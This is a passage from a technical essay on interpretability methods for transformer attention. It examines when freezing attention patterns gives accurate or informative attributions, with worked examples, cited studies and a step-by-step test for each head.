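Freezing attention does not explain this mismatch, because the researchers also froze the original model's attention patterns. One likely cause is the transcoders, which may approximate the MLP blocks less well once a perturbation has changed their inputs. Another is the frozen normalisation divisors, which Ameisen and colleagues suspect cause the errors in size. The copy could differ even more from the original model when the original's attention is not frozen.

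Steering experiments can have the same limitation. Ameisen and colleagues note that when they freeze attention during steering, the direct links in an attribution graph are nearly certain to pass the test. Only indirect effects, in which one feature changes a second, which then changes a third, can fail it.

In a separate test on 20 prompts, the researchers switched off each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72. The graph therefore usually puts the effects in roughly the right order, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how accurately it predicts their size.

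### How much of an effect survives freezing?

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared model outputs with and without fixed attention weights, the kind of comparison that the replacement model does not provide. They gave six language models, with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, pairs of similar sentences that call for different answers. They copied part of the residual stream from one sentence's run into the other's and measured how far the output moved toward the first sentence's answer. Then they repeated the patch with the attention weights of every later head held at their values from the unpatched run. The patches covered 18,221 combinations of task, model, layer and position, across 78 tasks that included grammar, sentiment and facts about cities.

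When Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the whole vector at a position, 90% of the effect, summed over all the combinations, remained with the attention pattern frozen. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on changes in attention.

The result was different for distributed alignment search, a method that trains a single direction so that copying only the component along it changes the answer. Freezing removed 0.39 of the effect of these learned directions. Copying along them often moved the output further than copying the whole vector did, and freezing removed 0.58 of this excess. At 4,300 combinations, the learned direction had an effect but the whole vector had no significant positive effect. Freezing removed 0.75 of the learned direction's effect at these combinations. This can happen because a well-chosen direction can raise an attention score that copying the whole vector leaves unchanged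 (Proposition 8).

Qwen2.5-0.5B shows both cases when it is given a film review and has to choose "great" or "terrible" as the verdict. Effects in the table are scaled so that replacing the whole review has an effect of 1. The effect of the whole vector is measured either by patching that position alone or by how much it adds to a patch at one other position, whichever is larger on the training pairs.

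| Patched position | Whole vector | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention frozen | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 89% |
| Last vector before the output | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 0% |

At "cherished", nearly all of the learned direction's effect came through attention. No heads remain after the point in the last row, so an excess can also arise without any change in attention.

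The effect at "cherished" was also very uneven. In one training run, the learned direction raised the last word's attention to the verb when the patch came from a negative review and lowered it when the patch came from a positive one. A small attention weight can rise much more than it can fall, and the answer moved by only 0.03 when attention fell. Almost all of the average effect therefore came from the pairs where attention rose.

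The share of a learned effect that depends on attention varies by task. In subject–verb agreement, freezing the attention pattern removed a median of 16% to 26% of the effect, depending on the model. It removed 57% to 72% in two other kinds of grammatical task. One involves words such as "ever", which need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence. The other involves sentences in which a word such as "what" stands for something missing later on.

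Much of the dependence on attention was in one row of each head's pattern, the row for the last position, which gives the model's answer. Freezing only that row removed 0.43 of the excess, about three-quarters of what freezing every row removed. Someone studying a single answer may therefore need to check far fewer rows than the full pattern contains.

The 0.90 for whole vectors is a ratio of two sums, so errors can cancel, and individual frozen predictions can be off by more than 10%. If freezing adds 0.2 to the effect at one position and removes 0.2 at another, the sum stays the same. The total also includes patches in late layers, where few heads remain to freeze. The sentences in each pair are similar, which may keep their attention patterns similar too. Patches between unrelated texts could give a lower figure.

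Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three grammatical tasks. In these models, attention accounted for 0.61 to 0.71 of the learned directions' excess over the whole vector, similar to the 0.57 to 0.72 in the small models on the same tasks. They did not sort any of these results by how sharp the heads were, so the 0.90 could come from near-one-hot rows that held their positions, from diffuse rows whose changes cancelled, or from tokens with similar values.

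### Steering and persuasion

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies vectors that control whether a model refuses a request, and finds that freezing the QK circuit in every layer reduces performance by only 8.83%.

One reason may be that adding the same steering vector at every position shifts every value in a head by the same amount, if one ignores normalisation. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the head's output also shifts by that amount whatever the weights are, so freezing the pattern keeps this part of the effect in full. The paper calls this shift the steering value vector and finds that, in some heads, it promotes similar tokens under every steering method tested.

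Steering can still move attention. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) measures how much weight heads give to the tokens that matter most for a task, before and after steering. With stronger steering, more rows lost weight on those tokens, which can harm performance on ordinary tasks. As a remedy, the paper removes from the steered queries the directions that move attention away from the important tokens.

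These findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. A frozen model may predict quite well whether steering makes a model refuse, but fail to predict the damage the same steering does to that model's other answers.

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), attention patterns account for much more of the effect. The experiments use multiple-choice questions. The researchers copied the output of one attention layer, at the answer-option tokens, from a run on a persuasive prompt into a run on an anonymised prompt. This changed where later heads, which the paper calls decision heads, attended.

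The researchers then tested these changes in two ways. They forced the new patterns onto an unpatched run to see whether the patterns alone would reproduce the effect. They also applied the patch while holding the decision heads at their old patterns to see whether the effect would disappear. The decision heads' patterns accounted for a substantial part of the effect, and a group of auxiliary heads generally accounted for less.

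Freezing removes more here than in the refusal experiment, plausibly because a model that answers by attending to one of several options can change its answer by changing where its heads attend. Frozen attention weights can accurately pass on changes in the original option's value, but they keep the head attending to that option.

### Frozen weights compared with the true slope

Analysts who do not want to freeze attention often use attribution patching instead. To estimate the effect of replacing an activation, this method multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient of the output. The gradient includes the response of the attention weights, so the estimate is accurate for very small changes, but the change from swapping in an activation from another prompt is usually larger.

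*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) studies the resulting errors in models from five families, ranging from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper's theory predicts large errors on this task for Pythia-410M and small ones for GPT-2. Keeping the slope of the attention weights therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction.

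Freezing attention patterns may even improve estimates of the effects of replacing activations. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing an output back to its inputs. It reports estimates closer to the measured effects than those from attribution patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a version of RelP that holds attention patterns and normalisation scales constant. This version also treats activation functions in the MLP blocks differently, so the improvement may not come from freezing attention.

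When a large edit is made to a near-tie, freezing the attention weights can give a smaller error than extrapolating from the slope. Suppose a row splits its attention evenly between values of 0 and 10, and a perturbation raises the score of the second position by 8. The output rises from 5 to almost 10. The slope predicts a rise of 20, which is impossible because a weighted average of 0 and 10 cannot exceed 10. Frozen weights predict no change, which is wrong by about 5, while the slope's prediction is wrong by about 15. The slope gives the better prediction only when the score rises by less than about 3.8.

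### Heads that compensate for one another

Changing one head can also alter the attention of later heads. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues found signs of this in Claude Haiku 3.5 in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Their prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Induction heads carry the name forward from its first mention.

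The researchers weakened the features that mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle, but only in the QK circuits of selected heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This required steering roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many.

Kamath and colleagues hypothesize that later heads compensate, so that when one head stops attending to "Sally", another may start. Freezing prevents this, so a frozen model would overstate the effect of steering a given set of heads. They leave closer study to future work. The result comes from a single prompt, and they do not give exact numbers of heads.

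Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple way to estimate it. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2 relative to the alternative. Later components have then made up for about 0.3. If the head had helped the correct answer, a negative estimate means that removing it made later components perform worse, which the paper describes as breakage instead of repair.

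Attention is only one source of self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarises earlier work that attributes part of it to layer normalisation and part to a small set of neurons in the MLP blocks. Freezing every attention pattern would leave the MLP response in place. In their comparison, Kamath and colleagues changed only the patterns of the unsteered heads, so the difference in the number of heads must come from attention.

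When a head is removed, later heads do not always compensate much by changing their attention patterns. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) compares two ways of removing attention heads. One sets a head's output to zero and lets later heads respond freely. The other also sets the output to zero, but gives all heads the attention weights recorded in an undisturbed run. The two methods gave similar results, so changes in later attention patterns had little influence on what this study measured.

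Freezing a near-one-hot attention pattern may be unsafe if the head compensates for another head. Suppose a head normally puts nearly all its attention on the first token and attends to "Sally" only when an earlier head fails to. Small perturbations to the original run barely change its pattern, but disabling the earlier head could raise the score of "Sally" by more than the margin and make the compensating head switch to it.

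*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that compensation can occur before a component fails. On the task with Mary and John, it finds seven heads whose response changes regularly with the size of the edit. All seven already counteract the component before it is edited. If such a head responds by shifting its attention, treating its pattern as fixed could cause an error even for a small edit.

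## Can a fixed pattern be accurate and still explain little?

In the Aunt Sally prompt from the previous section, Claude Haiku 3.5 completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues made an attribution graph for this prompt with the attention patterns frozen, and features at the first "Sally" link directly to the prediction "Sally". This amounts to saying that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to "Sally".

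That is correct but leaves out why the model attended there. An induction head picks out "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word. Researchers had already traced this matching in two-layer models by studying the QK circuit, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that one could see their graph as a step backwards.

A graph with frozen attention patterns leaves out more when the model answers a multiple-choice question. Haiku answers B when asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)" and to the token "B" itself. It does not show how the model determined that 1945 was right. If the model had chosen 1865, a frozen graph could have traced C to option C in the same way.

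### Heads whose main job is choosing a position

Both examples are lookups, the kind of attention for which freezing is most accurate. Suppose a head puts 0.98 of its attention on option B, with a wide score margin. Freezing its pattern is accurate for small perturbations, but once the pattern is set, the head only copies a letter. The model compared the options earlier, in the head's QK circuit and in the layers that feed it.

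Luger and colleagues found this division of labour in several heads of Haiku 3.5. One is an induction head that responds to rhyme. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" and promotes another line break. Its query contains a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, which matches a feature in the key that represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, just as an ordinary induction head copies a word. If the pattern were frozen, the explanation would be that the model predicted a line break because it attended to one, and it would leave out the rhyme.

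Sometimes the attended token is uninformative. In the Ivory Coast example, a head attended to "a" in a passage about Zambia. Freezing this head's pattern would show only that it copied something from "a". Luger and colleagues traced the attention to an earlier head, which attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and wrote features for Zambia at "a". The later head seems to link places that do not belong together. They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others.

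In other heads, the attention weight is the result of a calculation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. It finds heads that compare the number of characters in the current line with the width of earlier lines, which the model represents at the line-break tokens. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the count is slightly below the width. A frozen weight of 0.9 on that line break would record the result of the comparison but not explain how the head made it.

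*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) provides similar evidence from a study of how models keep track of what characters in a story believe. It reports that later heads find the answer using a pointer and an address, much as a computer program retrieves an item from memory.

### The case for freezing anyway

Ameisen and colleagues argue that freezing attention patterns gives attribution a precise meaning and splits the work in two. They acknowledge that their graphs do not attempt the second half, which is to explain why the model attends where it does. For their case studies, they focused on prompts where they thought attention was not the crux. They write that in many other cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

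Even a useful graph can have gaps for this reason. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The word "National" has very little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it affects the output mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph cannot show.

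Dividing the problem is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes a partial answer for a complete one. But nothing in a graph indicates when attention is the main thing that needs explaining. The links in the Aunt Sally graph are all genuine, and an analyst who did not already know about induction heads might not notice that anything was missing.

### Writing a score as a sum over pairs of features

With the normalisation divisor held constant, queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream, so one can break their dot product, the attention score, into parts. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, supplies the features. Let f_a be a feature at the query position with activation z_a, and let g_b be a feature at the key position with activation y_b. The score is then

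s = Σ_a Σ_b z_a y_b (f_aᵀ W_QK g_b) / √d + other terms

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives this formula, whose other terms come from biases. In practice, there are also terms for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Kamath and colleagues call the method QK attribution. They sort the terms by size and examine the largest, because a single score has 10,000 feature pairs if 100 features are active at each position.

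They also need to know which heads matter, so they calculate how much of each link in an attribution graph each head carries, using the head's OV circuit and its recorded attention weight. The number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers. They avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each link passes through only one head. The method keeps the fixed-pattern account of what each head copies and adds an account of why the head attended where it did.

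In the induction case, the largest terms for the heads that carry "Sally" forward suggest that, as a rule of thumb, these heads attend to names in general and especially to names of aunts and uncles. The preference for aunts and uncles depends on information that other heads have already copied from "Aunt" to "Sally". In those other heads, features for first names interact with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." Weakening the aunt-or-uncle features only in the QK circuits, as described in the previous section, stopped the model from repeating "Sally", which supports this account.

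One attention score can have several independent causes. When the name is "Aunt Mary Sue" and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" interact with features for the token after "Mary". Separately, aunt-or-uncle features at the two positions interact. Interactions across the two kinds of feature, such as "Mary" with aunt-or-uncle, are weak. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification, and they did not examine how the head uses word order.

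In the multiple-choice question about World War II, the attended tokens carry features that mark a correct answer. These interact with features that signal the need to choose an answer, and also with a constant bias in the query. The heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model has to pick one. To test this, the researchers weakened the correct-answer features in the keys of option B, and in two further tests also added them to option A or option C. These changes altered the model's answer, which supports the proposed mechanism.

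This explains why the model attended to B, but only partly explains how it identified B as the correct answer. The correct-answer features seem to combine a feature for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the phrase "end of World War 2" in the question. Reconstruction errors hide the inputs beyond that point.

Haiku correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads that attend from the colour word to "banana". Concordance heads attend more when the colour fits the object, and their output means roughly "plausible property". Discordance heads attend more when it does not fit, and their output means roughly "discordant statement". The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

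The researchers strengthened a feature for red and weakened one for yellow in the query of these heads. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also change the answer. The same heads appear to check sums. For 18 + 5 = 23, they match "5" with a feature for numbers that are five apart, and Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model first works out the sum.

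Freezing is both inaccurate and uninformative here. The colour word affects these heads through the query, while the value they copy comes from "banana". If an analyst freezes the attention weights and changes "yellow" to "red", the heads' outputs at the colour word will not change. Yet the frozen weights reproduce the original run exactly, and they may also predict the effect of a small change to "banana".

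Unlike QK attribution, some other methods do not depend on having good features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for matching directions in queries and keys without training an autoencoder. Earlier, in *Progress on Attention*, an Anthropic update from April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to learn matched pairs of query and key features directly. When each feature was a single direction, they could not reproduce the attention patterns well with a reasonably small number of active features, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction.

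### Competition between positions

A large QK attribution may not affect the attention pattern. If a pair of features adds 5 to the score of the attended position and 5 to every other score, softmax cancels the effect. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They can calculate attributions, including negative ones, at every position, but have to search by hand for those that kept attention away from a competing position.

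Luger and colleagues point out that a head can implement a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. The head in Gemma 7B that attends either to an apostrophe or to the beginning-of-text marker may work this way. When it attends to the marker, it could be doing so because there is no apostrophe, and breaking down the marker's own score would not show that.

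Another line of work accounts for how tokens compete for a head's attention. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), Franco and Crovella look for the smallest set of earlier components and write directions that made a head attend to a given token. Their method, ACC, replaces softmax with a linear substitute called relative attention. The paper's poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines relative attention as the token's score minus the average score of all the others.

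The average of the rivals' scores is a poor measure of competition, because softmax depends mostly on the highest scores. If the target has a score of 8, one rival has 7, and 98 other tokens have 0, the target's weight is 0.71. The table shows the effect of removing one of two signals.

| Signal removed | Fall in relative attention | New weight on target |
|---|---|---|
| One that lowered the rival's score by 3 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
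| One that lowered the 98 other scores by 1 each | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The first signal is by far the more important to the head's choice, but relative attention ranks it far below the second.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) correct this with ACC++. They split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, then split each output along the directions to which the head's QK circuit responds. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. They estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, then remove candidates in order of importance, recalculating softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are their explanation of the weight. Repeating the procedure on earlier heads gives a circuit for the whole prompt.

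The circuits are much smaller than those from ACC:

| Task | Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Links, ACC | Links, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Mary and John | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gendered pronouns | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Gendered pronouns | GPT-2 Small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
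| Gendered pronouns | Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| Greater-than | Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

Using the real softmax is only one reason for the difference, because ACC++ also chooses components and directions as pairs, while ACC chose them separately. The procedure removes signals greedily, so it may not find the smallest possible set. It also does not trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal.

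The results do show how much a fixed pattern can leave out. In GPT-2 Small, head 9.9 helps complete sentences like the one about Mary and John by attending to the correct name and copying it. If the correct name comes second in the opening pair, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the head relies on a signal that marks "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. If it comes first, the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. These two sets of signals reach the head's query and point in partly opposite directions. A fixed-pattern account would describe the head the same way in both cases.

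An AI model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and an AI judge checked them against other texts. By the paper's statistical test, 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

### The threshold and diffuse rows

ACC++ explains little about very broad attention because of how Franco and colleagues set the threshold. For a row with n available positions, the threshold is k/n, with k between 1.5 and 2.5. They chose this range because the plot of n times the attention weight for all rows bends there, between the many nearly uniform weights and the few concentrated ones.

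In a row of 100 positions, the threshold is 0.025 when k is 2.5. A uniform row gives each position only 0.01, so there is nothing to trace. If a head averages evenly over 50 of the 100 positions, each weight is 0.02, which is above the threshold at k = 1.5 but below it at k = 2.5. Whether ACC++ traces this head therefore depends on k. The researchers used 2.5 for the English sentences and 1.5 for a version in several languages, and leave a more principled rule to future work.

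The same threshold is hard to meet for near-one-hot rows. To bring a weight of 0.98 below 0.025, the removed signals must lower its log-odds by about 7.6, but a fall of 3.9 would be enough for a single competing position to reach equal weight. The explanation may therefore include signals that weren't necessary for the original weight to stay the largest.

### What would explain a broad averaging head?

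An explanation of a head that spreads its attention over a hundred tokens has to give the rule that sets the weights and say what the average is for, since there is no single choice of position to explain. If the rule depends only on distance, freezing the pattern may leave out very little. The first-layer heads that Gibson studied in GPT-2 Small come close to this, and what they copy is the most interesting thing about them. A fixed pattern can therefore explain more about such a head than about a lookup head, even if it predicts the lookup head's response more accurately.

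In some broad heads, the weights themselves carry information. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes heads in Haiku that help count the characters in a line. For the first few tokens of a line, such a head attends only to the preceding line break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, and the weight on the line break declines.

Suppose the switch comes after 5 tokens, the head looks back over at most 10, and the average token has 4 characters. While all the attention is on the line break, the head's output indicates about 5 × 4 = 20 characters. Once no attention is left on the line break, it indicates about 15 × 4 = 60. In between, the output is a mixture of the two, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. The change in attention weight along the line explains the output, and freezing a single row captures that weight at only one position.

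No single head gives a precise count, but five heads in the first layer together predict the number of characters with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. Inserting "@@", a marker used in lists of code changes, drew some of the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction of where the line should end. Across 180 inserted pairs of characters, the effect on the prediction correlated with how much attention each pair drew away from the line break.

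Other diffuse patterns have no such simple description. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained a small model to add two-digit numbers and found that it spread information about each token across all positions, which made its method very hard to follow. To address this, they continue training a model while penalising the number of connections between tokens. After this training, GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its possible connections, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. The circuits they found for specific tasks had up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. These circuits explain the retrained model, but the original may have worked differently.

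A broad head may also be only part of a behaviour that involves several heads. Suppose head A splits its attention evenly between two tokens and head B attends only to the second token. Doubling A's pattern and subtracting B's leaves a weight of 1 on the first token and 0 on the second. A later layer that combines the heads' outputs this way reads only the first token, even though head A looks diffuse on its own.

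Jermyn and colleagues looked for such combinations with multi-token transcoders, networks that imitate an attention layer using features that can move between positions. Each feature has its own attention pattern, a weighted sum of the patterns of the layer's heads in which weights can be negative. They trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence that models spread some behaviours over several heads. A separate test on two layers, using the heads' values, suggested that some behaviours also span layers.

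Multi-token transcoders do not explain why a model attends where it does, because they build their patterns from those the model has already computed. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead replace the attention layer with many simpler units with their own QK circuits. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs built from such units for Qwen3-1.7B, along with the pairs of features that contribute most to each unit's attention. The new QK circuits can still be hard to interpret, and they may not match the way the original heads choose positions.

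By May 2026, Luger and colleagues were more cautious about behaviours spread over several heads. They still suspected that such behaviours exist, but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. The line-breaking heads do not meet their standard because each one makes sense on its own. The evidence that the right unit is larger than a head therefore comes mainly from how well the replacement networks fit.

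## How can an analyst decide, head by head, whether to freeze?

The error from freezing depends on the perturbation and the values as well as the attention pattern, so an analyst has to test each row against a particular perturbation. This takes little work for most rows with the formulas from earlier sections.

### The procedure

1. Choose the perturbation, its size, and the largest error you would accept. If only one logit matters, replace each value with its contribution to that logit, so that every value is a single number.
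2. Compute how much the perturbation changes each score in the row.
3. Read off the top weight and the score margin. If a rival gains more on the top position than it was behind, the head switches. Then find the most weight that score changes of this size can move, and multiply it by the largest distance between two values. If the result is below the acceptable error, freeze the row and stop.
4. Compute the covariance of the score changes and the values, Σ_j p_j d_j (v_j − o). A large result is a warning. A small one is reassuring only if the score changes are small too.
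5. Recompute the weights from the new scores. The exact error is Σ_j (p′_j − p_j) v′_j, where v′_j are the values after the perturbation.

Steps 3 to 5 need only a few sums over one row. Step 2 also takes little compute if the perturbation acts directly on the head's input and normalisation stays fixed, because the score changes are then dot products with recorded queries and keys. For an edit many layers earlier, computing the score changes exactly requires running the perturbed model up to that head. An analyst testing a single perturbation may as well do that and go straight to step 5. Steps 3 and 4 save time when screening thousands of perturbations, such as every feature in an attribution graph.

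*Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) applied a version of step 3 to real models. The perturbation was the difference in parameters between a language model and a related model also trained to read images. Let G be the log-odds of the top attention weight before the perturbation, and B the largest change in any score relative to the top score. After the perturbation, the total attention weight on all other positions is at most sigmoid(B − G). This bound is at least as tight as the one given earlier, because B is at most twice the largest score change.

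In the last ten or so layers of Qwen3-8B, the median G was 2.36, and the median B between that model and Qwen3-VL was 2.06. A row with exactly these values would keep at least 0.57 of its weight on the top position. For Qwen2.5-VL, the medians were 1.18 and 5.01, which lower that minimum to 0.02. Consistent with these minimums, the first token received about 0.70 of the attention in Qwen3-VL and 0.03 in Qwen2.5-VL. Measuring G for a 7-billion-parameter model took 15 prompts and about 8 seconds on one GPU, but measuring B requires both models.

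Step 3 also works for a group of positions. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) proves that if every score in the group is at least m above each of the N scores outside it, the outside positions together receive at most N exp(−m) of the weight. For a group of two copies of a word, with 1,000 other positions and m = 10, the other positions receive at most 0.05 of the weight. If the two copies have the same value, an analyst can treat them as one position.

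### A worked example

The table shows two versions of a row with weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. In both, a perturbation changes the scores but not the values. The versions differ only in the third value.

| Position | Weight | Score change | New weight | Opposed values | Similar values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.5 | 0.538 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.253 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.10 | +0.5 | 0.209 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

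Suppose the largest acceptable error is 0.05. Position 1 leads position 2 by a score margin of ln(0.70/0.20) = 1.25, and position 2 gains only 0.5 on position 1. Position 3 gains 1.0 but starts 1.95 behind, so the head does not switch to either position.

If the scores change by at most 0.5, at most 0.245 of the weight in any row can move. In the version with similar values, the values are no more than 0.1 apart, so the error cannot exceed 0.024 and the analyst can freeze the pattern without further checks. In the version with opposed values, the values are up to 2.0 apart, so the same calculation only limits the error to 0.49.

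For the opposed values, the original output is 0.78. The covariance is

0.70 × (−0.5) × (1.0 − 0.78) + 0.10 × 0.5 × (−1.0 − 0.78) = −0.077 − 0.089 = −0.166

Over half of this comes from position 3, which had a tenth of the weight. Recomputing the softmax gives an output of 0.557, so the exact error is −0.223 and the first-order estimate is about a quarter too small. The analyst should not freeze this row. With the similar values, the output falls from 0.980 to 0.975, an error of about −0.005.

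If the perturbation also raised the first of the opposed values from 1.0 to 1.2, the frozen head would predict a rise of 0.14 in the output, but the real output would fall by 0.115.

### Why a cut-off on entropy fails

Both versions of the row have an entropy of 0.80 nats, so a rule based only on entropy cannot distinguish them, even though one error is about 40 times the other. The next table applies a cut-off of 1 nat to these and two other rows, again with an acceptable error of 0.05 and all values between −1 and 1.

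| Row | Entropy, nats | Perturbation | Size of error | Result of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10, opposed values | 0.80 | As above | 0.223 | Freezes it, wrongly |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10, similar values | 0.80 | As above | 0.005 | Freezes it, rightly |
| 0.98, 0.02, values of 1 and −1 | 0.10 | Score gap falls by 5 | 1.46 | Freezes it, wrongly |
| 100 equal weights, half the values 1 and half −1 | 4.61 | One score rises by 1 | 0.017 | Rejects it, wrongly |

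Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 nats would reject the first row, but it would also reject the second and still accept the third. Testing the maximum weight instead has the same weakness.

### Recomputing or softening the softmax

When a row fails the test, the simplest remedy is to recompute its weights and keep the rest of the analysis linear. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) does this to correct attribution patching, which relies on slopes and so can miss a head that switches.

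Their method takes the query from one prompt, combines it with the keys from another, and recomputes the softmax exactly. It then multiplies the change in each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. This is the exact fixed-pattern error from step 5, with each value replaced by its estimated effect on the output. A similar calculation handles the keys. Doing this for every query and key in the model takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asks for a city's country, the correction removed most of the cases where attribution patching had badly underestimated an important component.

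The correction replaces one query or one key at a time, so it can miss attention self-repair, where only changing several scores at once has an effect. Edin and colleagues designed GIM for that case. In the backward pass, GIM recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2, which makes them more even because each becomes proportional to the square root of its original value.

In the earlier self-repair example, two tokens each had a weight of 0.495, and the output fell by 5.9 when both of their scores fell by 5. The ordinary slopes predict a fall of only 0.5, while the slope formula with softened weights predicts 7.5, which is much closer. But if only one score falls by 5, the output falls by 0.1 and the softened slope predicts 3.7. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM assumes the perturbation changes the scores together.

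The GIM paper tests its method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores methods for finding the part of a model responsible for a task. In the table, CPR measures how much of the model's performance the selected parts recover, averaged over selections of different sizes. CMD measures how far the selected parts' performance is from the full model's.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
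|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients (EAP) | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Gradients averaged over several inputs (EAP-IG-inputs) | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

The softened softmax may contribute little to GIM's performance. GIM also holds normalisation divisors constant and halves the gradient wherever two changing quantities are multiplied. The researchers removed each part in turn and measured how well the method identified the words that mattered to an answer. On yes/no questions with Gemma-2 2B, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the softening, to 0.37 without the constant divisors, and to 0.09 without the halving. On a hate-speech task with Qwen-2.5 1.5B, removing the softening raised the score from 0.80 to 0.85.

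Edin and colleagues object that treating attention weights as constants discards potentially crucial information, but their benchmark tables include no method that does so. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) partly fills this gap by running RelP, which holds attention weights constant in the backward pass, on the same benchmark with Llama 3.1. It reports an average CMD of 0.08. GIM's average over its five Llama 3.1 tasks is 0.11.

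That is weak evidence for freezing, since the two groups ran their tests separately and CMD does not measure whether a component helps or hurts. GIM's lead in CPR may come from getting those signs right. Still, constant weights do not seem to make the results much worse here. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large on the task with Mary and John, the *RelP* paper also reports a correlation of 0.956 between its estimates and the measured effects, against 0.006 for attribution patching. Such gains may not come from holding the attention weights constant.

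### Errors from many heads

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the errors from freezing them add up too. Suppose each of 12 heads has an error of 0.04 and the analyst accepts up to 0.05 per head. All 12 pass, but the layer is off by 0.48 if the errors have the same sign, and typically by about 0.14 if the signs are random. It is safer to set the acceptable error for the whole layer and sum the heads' errors with their signs.

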